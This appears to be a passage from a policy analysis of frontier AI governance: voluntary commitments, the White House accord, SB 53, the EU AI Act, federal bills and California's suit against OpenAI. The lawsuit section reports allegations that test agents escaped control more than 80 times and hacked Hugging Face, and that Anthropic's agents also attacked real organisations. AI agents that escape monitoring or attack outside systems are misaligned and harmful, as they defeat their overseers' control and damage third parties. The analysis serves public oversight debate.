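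Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for this by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. Its founders know more about frontier models than almost anyone else, but they would benefit from rules that they already meet and smaller competitors don't. They could also leave out the requirements they find most inconvenient, such as a published limit on acceptable risk. Giving outside experts a majority of the votes would help with both problems, but it wouldn't bind companies that refused to join, and OpenAI's December proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the rules.

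## Voluntary promises and legal duties

The five recommendations that OpenAI publicly adopted in September 2024 have no legal force, and the company gave outsiders no way to enforce them.

### Why companies don't carry out what they accept

Careful developers risk losing customers to faster rivals, and they pay for precautions that mostly benefit outsiders such as Hugging Face. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, uses so much computing power that managers will be tempted to cut it after a year without incidents.

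Secrecy makes it easier for a company to break a promise, since outsiders rarely find out. If they do, vague wording may still prevent them from proving it. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Jason Kwon later described the promise to senators as 20% of the company's computing resources for safety research, which sounds like more computing power for a much broader purpose. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept the promise in either form, and nobody had the right to sue if it did not.

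### Who can enforce a commitment

| Form | Example | Who can enforce it | What happens if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The SSC's advice to OpenAI's board in 2024 | The board or managers who received it | Usually nothing |
| Public promise | Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators "employee-like" access | Nobody directly. A consumer protection agency can sue if the promise misled people | Criticism, and sometimes a lawsuit for deception |
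| Contract term | METR's right to publish its findings about Anthropic | The other party to the contract | A court can order compliance or damages, but the parties can also agree to drop the term |
| Legal duty | California's requirement to publish a safety framework | The state's attorney general | Fines |

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California over its restructuring is part voluntary promise and part legal duty. Politico called it binding, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), and the other party is a public official who can go to court.

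Deception law also gives public promises some force. A company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have may face a lawsuit even if no law required those safeguards. But specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. A prosecutor can measure a company's conduct against a promise to stop a dangerous test within 30 minutes, but not against a statement that it "will explore more opportunities". Company lawyers therefore have a good reason to prefer vague promises. A law that sets a minimum for every company removes some of the advantage of being vague.

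### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to:

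- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways";
- empower an internal team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that somebody fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the same controls work;
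- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this, receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices.

The accord improves on OpenAI's 2024 recommendations in one way, by explicitly covering containment during training. But none of its four layers requires a company to publish what the auditor finds, protect its weights from theft, or let the board committee stop a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also does not set up a common auditor or specify a testing method. A company could hire a friendly auditor, define the task narrowly and keep the result private without breaking the accord's terms.

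Some signatories would have to change much more than others to comply. OpenAI already had a board committee, internal monitoring and outside evaluators, while Meta had left risk decisions to its senior managers and xAI had left them to individual employees. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

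#### What has happened since

The signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House then announced some dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls.
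- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Its board committee "will aim" to have met by then to review compliance with the accord.

These dates are useful because outsiders can check some of them. If xAI hasn't named an auditor by January, for example, journalists can ask why. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their most basic audit takes weeks to a few months, so the first results are unlikely before 2027. And a committee of the company's own board will review compliance.

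The administration had already set up a separate voluntary scheme for the government to review models before release. Trump ordered a framework for it in June, and officials finished it by the 1 August deadline. Before a briefing for companies, Semafor reported that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework. If it stayed unpublished, companies not at the briefing would have had to decide whether to join the scheme without having read its rules.

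In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027.

### What the law requires

California passed the first US law aimed at frontier developers, SB 53, in September 2025. A year earlier, its governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York's RAISE Act closely resembles the California law.

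| Law | Governance, security and disclosure | Incident reporting | Whistleblowers | Audit | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover internal governance and the security of unreleased weights. Publish a report with each new model. Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | To the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Protects staff who work on serious risks. Large developers need an anonymous internal channel | None required. Developers must describe any use of outside assessors | Up to $1 million per violation |
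| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed 9 September 2026. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No new duties on developers | None | None | SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors | None for a developer that doesn't take part |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services | To the state within 72 hours | No new protection | None required | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
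| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models. Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the model and its infrastructure, and keep documents for the authorities | To the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" | EU whistleblower law covers reports of violations | Testing required, but not by outsiders | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
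| EU code of practice, July 2025, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | A framework and model reports for the AI Office. Security must address outside attackers other than states, and insiders | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Developers tell staff about their policy each year and don't retaliate | Outside evaluators for the most serious risks, with exceptions | None of its own |

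Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the EU AI Act, but it must find its own way to show that it does.

SB 53's most important requirement is that a developer must follow its own framework. In 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was a public promise that the company could break without legal penalty. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework. But the developer still writes the framework, so it can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. A vague promise, such as one to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, is also almost as hard to enforce in court as a voluntary one.

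The law on incidents has a large gap. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Breaking into another company's servers doesn't clearly meet either test, which explains why Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought the transparency laws would not have covered the summer's events. The EU Act applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover a research prototype that its developer never meant to release.

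The maximum fines also differ. A company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million under the EU Act, but at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53, which is less than some audits cost. For a company of that size, the publicity and the prospect of further lawsuits probably matter more than the SB 53 fine.

#### California's scheme for auditors

SB 813 has a state agency set requirements for verification organisations, including for their expertise. Senator McNerney's office calls it the first AI safety law of its kind in the US. AB 1405's register sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

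A voluntary scheme will mostly attract companies that expect to pass. It might still be worth having because it could help build a supply of qualified auditors, and the lack of them is one of the main arguments against requiring audits. If insurers or customers start asking for developers to be verified, the state will already have a way to decide who is qualified to verify them.

### Federal bills and limits on state laws

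By early December 2026 Congress hadn't passed a comparable law for frontier developers, nor one that overrides the states' laws.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the main proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes requirements that go well beyond SB 53. Large developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also give CAISI, the government's testing centre, a basis in law and $100 million a year for three years.

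In return, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build models, but could still regulate how people use them. Both the ban on state rules and the audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters.

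The lawmakers then split up the draft. They put its safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July and which includes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

The midterm elections changed the FRONTIER Act's prospects, because Democrats won both chambers and in January will take over the House committee that holds the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. A bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress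 meets must start again, so the rewritten version matters more than the July text. To become law, the rewritten version would also need the signature of a president who prefers self-policing, or enough votes to override his veto.

#### The argument about state laws

Supporters of a single federal standard say that companies can't comply with fifty sets of rules and that the US would fall behind China if they had to. Opponents answer that Congress has been slow to regulate technology while states have acted. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, who called tying the states' hands "a generational mistake". In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed an earlier attempt to block state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney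 General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

So far the "patchwork" burdens frontier developers less than the argument implies, because New York copied so much from California. Trahan's rewrite would address most of the opponents' concern, though companies would still face different rules in states that wanted stricter ones.

Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The order doesn't repeal those laws, and Broadband Breakfast reported in June that the effort had stalled in the courts.

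### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls in San Francisco. It was the first state lawsuit specifically over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Everything below about OpenAI's conduct is an allegation unless stated otherwise, and no court has ruled on it.

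#### The claims

The case rests on two California laws that long predate frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

The central claim in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI's conduct did not match its public statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes, and assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight. He claims the company instead removed safeguards from dangerous models, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, broke its own internal policies, and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

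OpenAI's technical report supports part of this, since it describes the signs staff saw from May onwards. Removing safeguards for tests is normal, so it is weaker evidence of wrongdoing. Bonta also has to show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, and mistakes alone don't prove that. The complaint is also sometimes imprecise. It states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's report attributes the discovery to a separate alert about its own systems.

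#### The 80 incidents

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a website it should not have reached, so the number alone is a poor measure of the danger.

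Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. His office served a subpoena in September, and he says OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is true, it seriously weakens the case that a subpoena is enough to find out what a developer did. It would also be odd, because the restructuring agreement gave Bonta's office regular meetings with the company's senior staff and the Foundation's safety committee. He is now suing the Foundation too, although that agreement relies on the Foundation to oversee the company.

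#### What California wants

Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to train and test its models safely. He also wants the company to return money it gained through unfair practices, give up the resulting profits, and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

The total fine depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fine would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can also count each misleading statement that reaches a customer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for more than 200,000 violations of this law and a similar one. The court orders could still matter more than any fine, because a judge could require outside monitoring of OpenAI's tests for years.

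The nuisance claim is harder to predict. Local governments in California used the same theory successfully against lead paint makers, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but lost a case against opioid manufacturers in 2021.

#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and the framework for reporting misalignment, and said the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

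Pusateri is right that OpenAI isn't the only developer whose agents attacked real organisations, since Anthropic's did too. That is a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue, but it doesn't rebut the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing. The measures OpenAI took after July don't rebut that claim either, though they may persuade a judge that fewer court orders are needed.

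#### The federal inquiry and other states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, is investigating several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. A federal case could use much the same legal theory as California's. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates it.

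Other states are also asking questions. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Pennsylvania and Alabama both have Republican attorneys general, so concern about the attack isn't confined to one party.

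### Self-policing, mandatory audits or a public regulator

#### Companies should police themselves

The people who build a model know most about it, and they can change their rules much faster than a legislature can change the law. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning about a month after the Hugging Face attack, while Congress held no vote on the FRONTIER Act all autumn. Companies also have reasons to be careful, since they can lose customers and be sued under existing law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has warned that big companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that serve as a "moat" against competitors.

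These are good arguments against detailed rules, but they don't show that companies can reliably police themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI had the experts, the money and the evidence, and it still let the evaluation continue. It made its fastest improvements after the attack became public. Lawsuits are also a poor deterrent to the worst harms, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people.

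#### Independent audits should be mandatory

A law requiring audits would keep the speed and knowledge of private companies but prevent developers from refusing an examination. The government wouldn't need to hire hundreds of specialists, and no developer would lose ground to a rival by agreeing to an audit that the rival avoids. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported outside auditing.

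Opponents can fairly object that an audit against a weak standard is worth little. The June draft would have auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a developer with an undemanding plan could get a clean report every six months, and customers might then trust it more than they should. The company would also hire its own auditor, as Enron did. A law can fix both problems by setting minimum requirements for the plan and having a public body assign the auditors, but officials would need enough expertise to do both well.

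#### A public regulator should examine developers directly

A regulator can arrive without an invitation or notice, read internal messages, question staff under legal protection and punish a company that misleads it. Bonta's account of his subpoenas, if accurate, is a good reason to give examiners standing access. The EU's AI Office has moved some way towards this, with the power since August 2026 to demand documents and evaluate models itself, including through their source code. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the US government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

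A government that can halt a model could use that power to harm a company it dislikes or spare one it favours. It can also abandon its own oversight, as the US government did when it dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board in the middle of an investigation. A developer's safety would then depend on who had won the last election. Fixed terms for the regulator's leaders and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce this risk but not remove it.

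### Where the three positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether audits are reliable enough to require, which depends on what the auditor has to establish. If a company kept good records, auditors can already find out whether its monitoring system covered every training run or whether staff stopped a test within 30 minutes. They can't yet establish that a model will behave well after release, particularly if it can detect when it is being tested. It therefore makes sense to require audits of a company's practices now, but not yet to require certificates that its models are safe.

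Supporters and opponents of a regulator also disagree about whether officials have the skill. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and its British counterpart has tested models before release, which shows that government teams can do useful technical work. Money is part of the difficulty. The $100 million in the June draft would pay for about 250 specialists at $400,000 a year each, including overheads. That is a serious team, though its members could probably earn much more at the companies they examined. A regulator could start by demanding incident logs, which takes less expertise than judging whether a model is safe.

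The last dispute is whether rules would slow the safer companies and help the others. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of a version of this worry. The worry is strongest for rules that bind only some competitors. If every developer had to give outside evaluators 20 business days before a release, a careful company would not fall behind domestic rivals under the same rule, and a rival that had planned to allow only four days would be delayed the most. Foreign developers and companies below the $500 million revenue threshold could still get ahead.

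SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and doesn't seem to have slowed the leading developers much, since the year's big pauses and delays followed security incidents or the companies' own decisions. This is only limited evidence about stricter laws, because SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish documents and keep their promises. Nobody has yet tried a law that makes all the leading developers wait for an outsider's approval, so both sides are guessing how much of a burden that would be.
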